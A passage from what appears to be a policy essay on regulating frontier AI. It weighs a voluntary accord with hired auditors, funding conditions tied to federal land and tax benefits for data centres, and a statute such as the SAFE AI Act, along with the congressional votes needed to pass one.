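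The counterargument is that the accord may delay legislation. NIH's Guidelines may have helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s by making it easier to believe that the problem was under control. The accord could have the same effect if lawmakers came to treat six hired auditors as a substitute for a regulator. Auditors who are chosen by their clients may also learn habits that a later law would have to undo.

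Speed is a limited advantage, because the recent biology policies were overdue and the lease terms for AI data centres lasted only about six months.

The case for conditions is stronger when they supplement a law. A statute might set a minimum for every developer, while the terms for building on a federal site might require better security because the site would hold especially valuable model weights. A company could avoid the extra duties by building elsewhere, but it would still have to meet the minimum. In biology, the select agent laws and NIH's conditions already overlap in roughly this way.

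### Going straight to a statute

A statute can bind developers that would decline a funding condition, and these may be the ones officials have most reason to worry about. It also doesn't depend on a benefit large enough to interest a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Courts can check whether an official acted within the law. That would protect both developers and the public, and it explains why the Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute, which agree on little, both want limits on the executive's present powers. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Frazier and Rozenshtein also conclude that stability will have to come from Congress.

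Such a law would be hard to pass. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him, assuming every Democrat voted the same way. The SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor and a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety suggest that some Republican votes are available, but still far fewer than the 30 or so needed in the House.

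A second objection is that Congress would be writing law for models that don't exist yet. A threshold that seems sensible in 2027 could be useless by the time it applies. As with laboratories, Congress could leave the technical standards to an agency, and all three bills would create one. It is uncertain whether such an agency could hire enough specialists on a government budget, and the present testing centre's $10 million would not pay for many.

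Delay is a more serious objection, but drafters can shorten the delay. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, well before most of its other measures applied. Congress could have simple duties, such as incident reporting, take effect just as early, because they don't require a finished standard.

Congress could also write funding conditions into statute. A law might bar companies from claiming a federal tax benefit for an AI data centre, or leasing federal land for one, unless every frontier model trained or run there has passed an outside evaluation. A later president could not revoke such a condition by executive order, and courts could interpret it. The condition would not cover developers that built without the tax benefit or federal land, so Congress would have to decide whether they were few and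 careful enough to leave alone.
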